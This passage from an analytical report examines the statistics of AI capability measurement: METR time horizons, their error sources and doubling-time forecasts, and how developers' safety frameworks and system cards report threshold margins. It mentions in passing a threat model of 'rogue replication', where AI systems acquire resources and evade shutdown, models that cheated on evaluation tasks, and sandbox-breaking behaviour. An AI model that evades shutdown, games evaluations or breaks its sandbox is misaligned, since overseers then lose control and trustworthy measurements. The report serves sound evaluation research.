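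For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, so the spline barely changes the margin of a model like Opus 4.6. It does change how much protection a margin of a given number of doublings can be expected to provide. The range from 2 to 30 minutes spans almost four doublings. With a threshold at 30 minutes, a model with a 3-minute horizon would have had a margin of 3.3 doublings, but a modest improvement would have used it up. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the present range of about 30 hours. If difficulty is flat somewhere between 12 and 40 hours, a safety buffer that looks generous in doublings would give little protection, while if difficulty is steep there, the buffer would give more protection than it appears to.

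Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's horizons follow the ability scores α from the item-response model almost perfectly, more closely than their own horizons do. METR's figures may therefore be an excellent index of ability, useful for ranking models or following a trend, even where they are poor estimates of task length. A developer whose threshold is set in hours still needs a good estimate of task length, unless it can convert the threshold to an ability score.

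### Typical tasks and average tasks

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which suit work that needs better than even odds of success. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used an item-response model to compare growth trends and also concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstate ability by roughly a factor of ten. This conclusion depends on whether the 80% refers to the model's success rate on a typical task, meaning one of average difficulty for its length, or to its average success rate over all tasks of that length. Moss calls the second rate marginal and considers it more useful.

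The two differ because success rates cannot go above 100%. Suppose that, at each length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are easier and raise the log odds of success by 2.5, and a third are harder and lower them by 2.5.

| Typical task | Easier task | Harder task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% | 2% | 32% |

When the typical success rate is 80%, the rate on easier tasks has little room to rise, so the harder tasks lower the average to 68%. To average 80%, the model would need tasks with a typical success rate of 92%. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, those tasks are less than a third as long. At 50%, the gains on easier tasks balance the losses on harder ones, and the two definitions agree.

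Moss found much more scatter than in this example. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes on typical tasks but 0.8 minutes on average. METR's figure was about 15 minutes, which Moss took to be an estimate for typical tasks.

In the comments on the post, Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of METR's measure, replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, which makes its figure closer to the average. Barry agreed, and Moss conceded that the original reading of METR's method was wrong. Barry had also built a Bayesian model that uses the average-task definition. It gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

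Barry's best guess is that the results disagree because the two analyses treated human times differently. Moss used a single measure of scatter for tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated ones, so a task whose length an expert misjudged looks unusually hard or easy. Barry handled the two groups separately and calculated the horizons only for tasks with measured times. Moss replied that this could explain the gap and that results at 80% depend heavily on prior assumptions. The tenfold overstatement is therefore not established, and even the direction of the error is in doubt. An 80% horizon is too uncertain to support a safety argument by itself.

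This dispute does not affect a margin based on the 50% horizon, but the scatter still matters for tasks beyond that horizon. In the last row of the table, a model that succeeds on 20% of runs at a typical long task averages 32% over all tasks of that length, because it does well on the easier third. Someone trying to misuse the model may be able to choose the easier tasks.

### Noise in the human times

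METR's fit treats each human time as exact. Barry estimated the error in these times by comparing different people's successful attempts at the same task. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of roughly 3 of the true length, and averaging two successful attempts reduces that factor to about 2. For tasks where experts had estimated the length before anyone was timed, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length.

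According to METR's January release, only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have measured times, one fewer than before METR enlarged the suite. The other 26 have estimated times, which the bootstrap treats as if they were measured.

Random errors in the recorded times can bias horizons in either direction. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have times that are too long. Suppose true lengths are spread around 1 hour with a standard deviation of 3 doublings, and the estimates have an error of 1.5 doublings, about what Barry found. A task with an estimate of 30 hours would then typically take about 15. A model that succeeds on it is credited with a 30-hour task, which lengthens the 50% horizon of the most capable models. Noise shortens 80% horizons, because they are affected more by hard tasks whose recorded times are too short.

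Barry first checked for gross overestimates by capping every time estimate at 8 hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some remained above 8 hours, so a few extremely long estimates cannot explain the results.

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, addresses the noise more generally. An analyst can't remove unknown errors from the times, but can add more errors of the same kind and measure how the estimate changes. Barry generated 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels and refitted the curve to each one. The average horizon rose with the noise, and Barry extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6, with the unadjusted figures calculated from Barry's percentages where necessary.

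| Curve | 50% horizon, unadjusted | Adjusted for noise | Margin to 40 hours, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 1.7, rising to 2.4 |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 1.8, rising to 2.5 |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 2.3, unchanged |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.8, rising to 2.6 |

According to Barry, allowing for noise could reduce the horizon from METR's curve by 25% to 40%. The adjustment also brings the four curves much closer together, which suggests that some of their disagreement came from the noise. The shared slope barely changes, perhaps because all the models determine it, so errors in a few long tasks have little influence.

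These numbers are uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0 to 150%, depending on the dataset. Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. With local regression, some of the altered datasets produced curves that never crossed 50%, so the method gave no estimate of the horizon. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizon.

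Another flaw in the human times has the opposite effect. METR leaves out failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take more than ten. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, about enough to offset Barry's adjustment for noise. Kwa, writing for METR, explained that it left out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Kwa also noted that using the ordinary average of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer. It is therefore unclear whether better human times would make Opus 4.6's margin larger or smaller.

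### Alternatives inside the published interval

Barry concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly lower the 50% horizons of recent models but leave them inside the published intervals. For Opus 4.6, every horizon in the table above lies between 6.8 and 12 hours, inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates reached the edge of the interval, at between 5.2 and 5.6 hours, only when Barry combined the noise adjustment with the exclusion of METR's public tasks. Barry thinks the biggest sources of uncertainty are still the choice of tasks and the fact that human time is a poor guide to what models find difficult.

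This is decent evidence that the broad finding, a horizon of hours rather than minutes or weeks, does not depend on the logistic formula. It is weaker evidence that the interval is wide enough. A 95% interval that accounts only for which tasks were sampled leaves out the additional error from a wrong curve or wrong times. For Opus 4.6, including that error hardly matters because the interval is already so wide. An extra uncertainty of 0.6 doublings either way, if independent, would increase the average distance from the middle of the interval to its ends from 1.8 doublings to 1.9.

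Older models have narrower intervals, and a plausible error can move an estimate outside them. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For o3, an upward shift of that size would raise the horizon from 2.0 hours to 4.6, above the published upper limit of 3.4. Nguyen and Fithian's results for mid-range models show that changing the curve alone can also move an estimate outside its interval. Adding more long tasks would narrow the intervals further, but if the times for those tasks are guesses, the errors that the intervals omit would make up a growing share of the total error.

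Barry's comparisons also concern central estimates, whereas a rule-out claim depends on the upper limit. A different curve moves Opus 4.6's central estimate from 12 hours to 8.4, but a developer can't infer from this how the upper limit of 66 hours would change. The limit might fall a long way with a shared slope, because the longest horizons in a bootstrap tend to come from resamples in which the model's own slope is nearly flat. An evaluator would have to rerun the whole bootstrap with each curve to find out.

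Until someone does that, a developer that switches to a curve with a lower central estimate gains margin without showing that the model is any further from dangerous capability. For Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable curves changes the margin by up to 0.6 doublings. An evaluator can guard against such switching by specifying the curve, and the rule for estimating human times, before the model attempts its first task.

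## From a margin in capability to a margin in time

To plan new safeguards or another round of tests, a developer needs a date as well as a margin. Multiplying the margin M by the doubling time D estimates the time until a successor reaches the threshold, since a released model does not keep improving at this pace. The estimate can be wrong because M or D is wrong, or because D changes over time.

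METR's two estimates of the doubling time, 131 and 89 days, average 110 days, or 3.6 months. At that pace, three doublings take about 11 months.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the error in M can matter. Its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress. With a 40-hour threshold, the central margin is 1.7 doublings, or about six months, which puts the crossing in August 2026, counting from the model's release in February. The lower end of the interval puts the crossing in December 2026, and the upper end puts it in November 2025, in which case Opus 4.6 would already have been past the threshold at release.

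The doubling time has an interval too. In the item-response analysis of METR's data described earlier, Moss estimated it at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. If 3.6 months is uncertain by a similar 0.7 months either way, and a margin of 3 doublings is uncertain by 1 either way, the possibilities look like this:

| Margin | Doubling time 2.9 months | 3.6 months | 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
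| 2 doublings | 5.8 months | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| 3 doublings | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| 4 doublings | 11.6 | 14.4 | 17.2 |

The two errors are unlikely to both be extreme. If they are independent, the 95% range for the time left is about 7 to 15 months, hardly wider than the 7 to 14 months from the error in M alone. The error in D matters more for distant thresholds, because it accumulates with every doubling. With these numbers, the two errors contribute equally at a margin of about 5 doublings. Opus 4.6 is much closer to the threshold than that, so a better estimate of the doubling time would barely narrow the range.

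### When the level and the rate are wrong together

The errors are usually not independent, because the newest model supplies the current level and is also the last point on the trend line. If the test overstates its horizon, M is too small and the line is too steep, and both mistakes make the time left look too short. If the test understates its horizon, both make the time left look too long. In the formula for the variance,

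var(M × D) ≈ D² var(M) + M² var(D) + 2MD cov(M, D)

the covariance is then positive. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 widens the range from 7–15 months to about 6–16.

A trend fitted to only two models exaggerates the effect, which makes it easy to see. METR measured a horizon of 2.0 hours for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and measured Opus 4.6 about ten months later. The table treats o3's horizon as exact and uses three values for Opus 4.6.

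| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Margin to 40 hours | Doubling time since o3 | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 2.9 doublings | 7.1 months | 21 months |
| 12 hours | 1.7 | 3.9 | 7 months |
| 66 hours | −0.7 | 2.0 | already past |

With the doubling time fixed at 3.9 months, the first row would give 11 months instead of 21.

Fitting the trend to more models reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose an evaluator fits a line to ten models released two months apart, with a true doubling time of 3.6 months, and overestimates the last model's horizon by one doubling. The fitted doubling time falls to 3.3 months. If the true margin is 3 doublings, or 10.8 months, the evaluator reports 2 doublings, or 6.6 months. According to Moss, METR fits its trend by ordinary least squares, which gives every model the same weight however noisy its horizon estimate is. The newest models have the noisiest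 estimates, and points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope.

Errors that affect all models equally change the rate much less. If every human time in the suite is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the slope does not change. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to more than four months, while a 10% error in the doubling time changes a three-doubling margin by about one month.

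ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change the slope. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks. The test would then understate the horizons of recent models more than those of older models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than published.

### Trends that agree about the past

Everything so far assumes a constant doubling time, which the historical record makes doubtful. In METR's first dataset, horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. Three doublings would take 21 months at that rate, but only 9 months at the rate estimated for models since 2024. The choice of starting year therefore depends on whether one thinks progress has sped up permanently, which the fit cannot establish. METR (2026) also found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in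 the suite.

Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. It found no comparable acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it had little chance of detecting one. A developer whose threshold concerns work that is harder to check should not assume the faster rate applies. Naam reports that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

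Even if everyone used the same tasks and the same starting year, the shape of the trend would still be uncertain. Moss fitted linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating trends in ability over time to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2. On the ability scale used, a linear trend means that the horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Growth is faster than exponential in the quadratic trend and can be faster or slower in the power law, while the saturating trend levels off at a ceiling. All four had nearly identical scores for predicting results left out of the fit.

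They differ on when the 50% horizon will reach one month, and much more on when it will reach 125 years. Moss takes the 125-year figure from forecasts of fully automated coding.

| Trend in ability | Horizon of one month (95% interval) | Horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
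| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

For the one-month horizon, the linear interval is 14 months wide. An interval covering the first three trends would be 26 months wide and would still exclude the possibility that the horizon never reaches one month. Moss warns that all these intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as known.

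Kwa objected that the data go back to 2019, and that most of the alternative shapes would fit the early models badly. Moss then refitted the trends to all the models, and they still fitted about equally well, though none of the smooth curves could follow a visible kink in the data. METR's 2025 paper found that exponential growth in the horizon fitted much better than growth by a constant number of minutes or a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity by a fixed date. The two results are compatible because METR ruled out shapes that bend sharply over six years, while Moss compared gentler bends that have had little time to show up in the data.

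If the trend curves only slightly, the time to a nearby threshold changes little. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take 9.8 months instead of 10.8, a smaller change than the error in M usually causes. Ten doublings take 23 months instead of 36. If the pattern continued forever, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. Moss also fitted a curve of this kind, but the data barely moved the estimated date of the singularity from where the prior assumption had put it.

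The shape of the trend also determines how far a mistake about the current level shifts the forecast date. Moss's two definitions of the 80% horizon, one for typical tasks and one averaged over all tasks, give values that differ by a factor of 26 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's statisticians dispute the size of that gap, but it makes a good test of the conversion from capability to time. A factor of 26 is 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months at 4.3 months per doubling. Moss's linear trend matches this, reaching a one-month horizon 20 months later on the second definition than on the first, with the same delay for a 125-year horizon. With the quadratic trend, the delay is only 10 or 11 months, because growth is faster by then.

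*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection. Calling progress exponential presupposes a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and AI capability has no such scale. If the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes had a counterpart between 12 and 40 hours, Opus 4.6's successors could cover that range of METR's horizons in weeks. If each doubling there were twice as hard as usual, the six months would become a year.

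### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

A developer might hope that progress will level off before it reaches the threshold. Many technologies have followed an S-shaped path, and the beginning of such a path looks exponential. Let x be the horizon that an exponential trend would give at some date. An S-shaped trend with a ceiling of L hours gives

h = x / (1 + x/L)

While x is much smaller than L, the denominator is close to 1, so h is almost equal to x whatever the ceiling is, and the early data contain very little information about L. The next table starts from the date when the exponential trend reaches 12 hours, and again uses a doubling time of 3.6 months.

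| Ceiling | Horizon now | Time until the horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours | 6 months |
| 100 hours | 10.7 | 9 months |
| 50 hours | 9.7 | 15 months |
| 39 hours | 9.2 | Never |

The trend that crosses in six months and the trend that never crosses differ today by 0.4 doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 is nine times as wide as that difference. METR can measure models with shorter horizons more precisely, but the trends are even closer there, differing by 0.1 doublings at 3 hours.

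METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-shaped trend, since small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. It also says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing down. That is weak evidence against a ceiling, because the slowdown in the last row would be too small to see, but it also gives developers no reason to count on one. Any argument that progress will stop short of 40 hours has to rest on something other than the trend, such as a limit on the supply of computing power.

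### METR's projection for OpenAI's models

METR has used a margin in time in a published risk assessment. In August 2025, it judged that without a dramatic break in the trend, further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was very unlikely to lead to AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or to "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own. In its November report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reached a similar conclusion for the next six months and explained the calculation.

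The new model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This fitted a trend that doubles every 7 months and a trend that doubles every 4 months, lying inside the 95% interval of both. METR therefore drew thousands of possible pasts from its data instead of choosing one rate:

1. In each round of a hierarchical bootstrap, it estimated the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models together.
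2. It dated the model about 60 days earlier than its release, because OpenAI could have been using something equally capable internally.
3. It extended each round's trend forward from that date.
4. For each future date, it took the horizon that 97.5% of the rounds stayed below.

Estimating the horizon and the rate in the same round keeps the correlation between their errors, which calculating with two separate intervals would lose. The early start is also a sensible precaution, because at 3.6 months per doubling, 60 days of unseen progress uses up more than half a doubling of margin.

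This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger. It reasoned that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, since reviewing and correcting an AI's code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. It also expected agents to do worse in messy real situations than on its tasks. The 20-hour bound rests partly on confidential information from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

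Going from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours takes 0.6 doublings, or about two months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, which leaves little room for a mistake in the method. A trend that starts at the upper limit of 5 hours 50 minutes on the earlier date and doubles every 3.6 months reaches 22 hours by late April. METR's figure was lower because METR based its growth rates on several years of OpenAI's models, including years of slower progress.

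METR also checked how much its choices could change the starting point. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model had cheated as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. At the same pace, those changes bring the crossing forward by 1.3 and 1.8 months respectively. METR considered both changes too small to affect its conclusion, which is fair for either one alone.

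A harder problem was whether the suite could measure a 20-hour horizon at all. METR considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best model's performance on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The suite could therefore measure horizons at least that long, but METR had not shown that it could measure one of 20 hours.

Two months later METR replaced the suite, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new tasks. The same rise would increase the worst case from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 50 minutes, so a routine change of tasks would add about as much as the gap between the worst case and the 20-hour level. The March 2026 correction to the curve fitting would then lower the result to no less than about 16 hours 40 minutes.

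OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.2, came out in December with a horizon of about 6 hours on the new suite. This was well above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's figure, even allowing for the change of tasks, and well below the worst case for April. After a month, the projection still held as a bound on OpenAI's progress. It did not cover other companies, and it would soon have looked doubtful as a bound on the whole industry. In February, Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours was already close to the worst case for April, and its upper limit was five times as high. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the suite could measure, at around 16 hours.

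Cotra used a simpler method for her January 2026 forecast for the whole field. She extrapolated from Opus 4.5's horizon of about 5 hours at the long-run pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, which gave somewhat under 20 hours for the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has since used an index of benchmark scores to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, it is above Cotra's central forecast but within her 80th percentile of 40 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 3.6 months after Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 68 hours by November starting from that model's central estimate, or 30 hours starting from its lower limit. An index is a rough substitute for a direct measurement, but Todd's figure suggests that Opus 4.6's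 horizon was overstated, that growth slowed after February, or both.

By the same figure, the best models pass 20 hours within a year of METR's report. METR's judgement that 20 hours was too low for a tenfold speed-up looks reasonable so far, since it found in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had only about doubled. However, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

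## What frontier safety frameworks and model reports disclose

AI developers publish their rules for capability margins in a safety framework, and their results in a system card, which accompanies a new model, or in a periodic risk report, which covers several models. A confidence interval can affect a release decision only if the developer calculates one and has a rule for using it.

### Thresholds stated in words

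*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each framework names capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. A threshold such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons does not specify a test score.

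Only one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the one for automated research, includes numbers. The other three concern AI that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones, or carry out sabotage from a position of trust. Anthropic will consider the automated research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at twice the baseline rate and automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. If a normal year multiplies effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 9, a year at twice that rate brings two years of progress and multiplies it by 81.

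This threshold is easier to reach because its wording counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and requires only a plausible link to automation. However, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so a model counts as below it when the evidence is inconclusive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi proposed a rule-out test with the opposite default, which assumes that the capability is present until the results show otherwise.

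Anthropic attaches no numerical buffer or confidence level to any of the four thresholds. It explains that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one, and asks developers for a strong argument instead. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder requirements, might be sensible, and these would work much like a buffer.

### The sixfold buffer

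The tests in Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, were supposed to give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that buffer lasts just under 10 months. If effective compute doubles twice as often, the buffer lasts about 5 months.

An evaluator must predict how a model's scores will change with scale to show that it has such a buffer, and that prediction also has an uncertainty interval. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict it confidently. The company had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

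Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also called for a buffer. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and to design early-warning tests that would allow for the gap between rounds. A buffer just large enough to cover that gap leaves no room for measurement noise. If noise makes a threefold margin look sixfold, and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the margin will run out in 6 months instead of about 10.

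Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, allowed the company to release a model with standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this and other early versions also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

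Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the automatic pause in February 2026, partly because of measurement problems. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), Anthropic said that models had approached some thresholds but that it could not establish whether they had crossed them, and that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Competition and the lack of regulation in the United States also contributed to the decision. A threshold is hard to enforce when tests cannot show whether a model has crossed it, but the same uncertainty is an equally good argument for a larger buffer, which would have kept the threshold and required the company to act earlier.

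### How Anthropic reported its confidence in 2026

Since then, Anthropic has mostly expressed its uncertainty in words. The table lists its successive verdicts on automated research and on novel chemical and biological weapons.

| Model and date | Automated research | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Not crossed, but "increasingly difficult" to rule out | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Not crossed, with less confidence than before | Not crossed |
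| Claude Mythos 5, June | Well below the company's engineers | Not crossed, a "much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | No sustained doubling attributable to AI | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Not crossed, but "uncertain" | Not crossed |

In February Anthropic added that ruling out the research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 rather than rely on those assessments alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. In June Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, even though it judged the model below the novel-weapons threshold.

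A reader cannot tell how much confidence fell from one row to the next. "Much less clear" might mean that the chance of having crossed the threshold rose from 2% to 10%, or from 20% to 45%, and a company should respond differently to those two increases.

Both thresholds also changed during the year and are listed as updated in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. For automated research, version 3.0 used progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Version 3.4 requires progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. The choice of baseline can determine whether progress counts as having doubled. Suppose a capability index now rises by 15 points a year, after averaging 7 a year in the past with a best sustained rate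 of 8. The current rate is 2.1 times the past average but 1.9 times the best sustained rate.

### The interval around a doubled pace of progress

Anthropic tracks the pace of progress with the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *Overview*, a summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that progress sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analyst places the break in the trend. The range reflects that choice and is not a confidence interval. Most of it lies above 2. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers, and a narrower range would not have changed that judgment.

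By November, Anthropic had reported a confidence interval for the speed-up. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The speed-up was 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold.

These figures do not support a rule-out claim. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require about 95 of the 100 refits to fall below 2, and only 68 did. On a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.087, and 1.88 is 0.062 below 2. To exclude 2 with the same central estimate, the standard error would have to fall to 0.038, which would require more than five times as much independent data. More benchmark runs on the same few models would probably not be enough, because a change of slope has to be estimated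 from a series of models.

One hundred refits is also a small sample, so the share at or above 2 is itself uncertain (exact 95% interval 23% to 42%). If the limits of 1.62 and 2.28 come from the same refits, only two or three refits lie beyond each limit. METR drew thousands of resamples for its projection of OpenAI's progress, and extra refits take very little compute compared with testing a model.

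thezvi argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold of 2 as met because the interval doesn't rule out a higher value. It doesn't, but Anthropic's policy does not require the company to rule the threshold out, and a central estimate of 1.88 doesn't show that progress has doubled. The two sides disagree about how to treat an inconclusive result, and the framework leaves that decision to Anthropic. thezvi also suspects that the official error bars on the index are too wide. That may be true for comparisons between models, where shared errors cancel, but a narrower interval around 1.88 would help Anthropic's case.

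Anthropic sometimes reaches a verdict on a different question from the one in its policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Under the policy, a doubling can count before anyone observes it, and attribution to AI only has to be plausible. If the measures are too noisy to detect a doubling, their failure to show one does not mean that none has happened.

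According to the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic's newest model was below the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November, the day after the date on the card, in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. An earlier version of the filing had said that it might do so "imminently". Zinner points out that both documents can be true, since the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. Someone who read only the card would not have learned that the company was about to declare the threshold met.

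The determination may not immediately trigger the policy's strictest check, an outside review, because a determination based on future models does not by itself place any current model past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic must commission the review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that it concludes has crossed that threshold. The reviewers must assess the rigour of the analysis, which would include its treatment of uncertainty.

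### Intervals for other published scores

Outsiders can calculate some intervals from published counts. The next table shows such intervals, calculated with the exact method and assuming every trial is independent. The network challenge results come from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, and the other results are for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Evaluation | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
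| Network attack challenges | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| Virus scenario: participants who said the task was impossible without the model | 13 of 16 | 54% to 96% |
| Rare-earth scenario: same question | 14 of 16 | 62% to 98% |
| ExploitGym, writing software exploits | 341 of 869 | 36% to 43% |
| CVE Rediscovery, finding known vulnerabilities | about 1,639 of 1,829 | 88% to 91% |

Anthropic described network challenges like those in the first row as key indicators of catastrophic risk. Claude Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had solved none of the four, but even that score leaves a one-sided upper bound of 53% on its success rate. With so few tasks, the test could rule out a threshold of 50% only if a model needed to pass every challenge to be dangerous, or if Anthropic had other evidence.

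In the biology exercise behind the next two rows, experts had 16 hours to work on a scientific scenario with the model's help. Nobody measured their performance without the model, so their answers are opinions about what they could have done alone. They worked in teams, and teammates may have given similar answers because they shared the same experience, so the true intervals are probably wider. Graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi objects that Anthropic does not make clear how high any of these numbers would have to be for the model to cross the novel-weapons threshold.

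Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that on CVE Rediscovery, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The 95% interval for this 8.3-point gap is about 6 to 11 points, even without pairing the two models' results on each vulnerability, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The intervals would be somewhat wider if results were correlated among vulnerabilities from the same software. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the margin of error for Mythos 5.2 would grow from 1.4 points to 2.4.

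Even a precise score on this test doesn't give a margin to Anthropic's upper cyber threshold. That threshold describes a model that can conduct whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay inside a system. No percentage of rediscovered vulnerabilities corresponds to that description, so nobody can subtract 89.6% from the threshold. The test is useful for ranking models and for showing that the newest one is less than half as far from a perfect score as a model that found 75%.

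Including unsolvable tasks can change a measured success rate by more than the sampling error. Not all of ExploitGym's 869 tasks are solvable. If a fifth of them were impossible, the model's success rate would be 49% on the rest, compared with 39% on the full set. That difference is three times as large as the sampling error in either direction.

Some results are published without counts. METR's evaluation of an early version of Mythos 5.2 included a statement from Anthropic that the model solved "a clear majority" of an internal benchmark of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. If the benchmark has 10 tasks, "a clear majority" could mean 7 successes, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93% for the success rate. If it has 100 tasks, 70 successes would give an interval of 60% to 79%. Anthropic could have published the number of tasks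 and the number solved without revealing the tasks.

### Scores without a stated cut-off

In 2025 a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices argued that the companies' reports mostly failed to support their claims of safety. The researcher mainly objected that the companies gave scores, many of them high, without explaining why those scores indicated that a model was safe or what result would have changed that conclusion.

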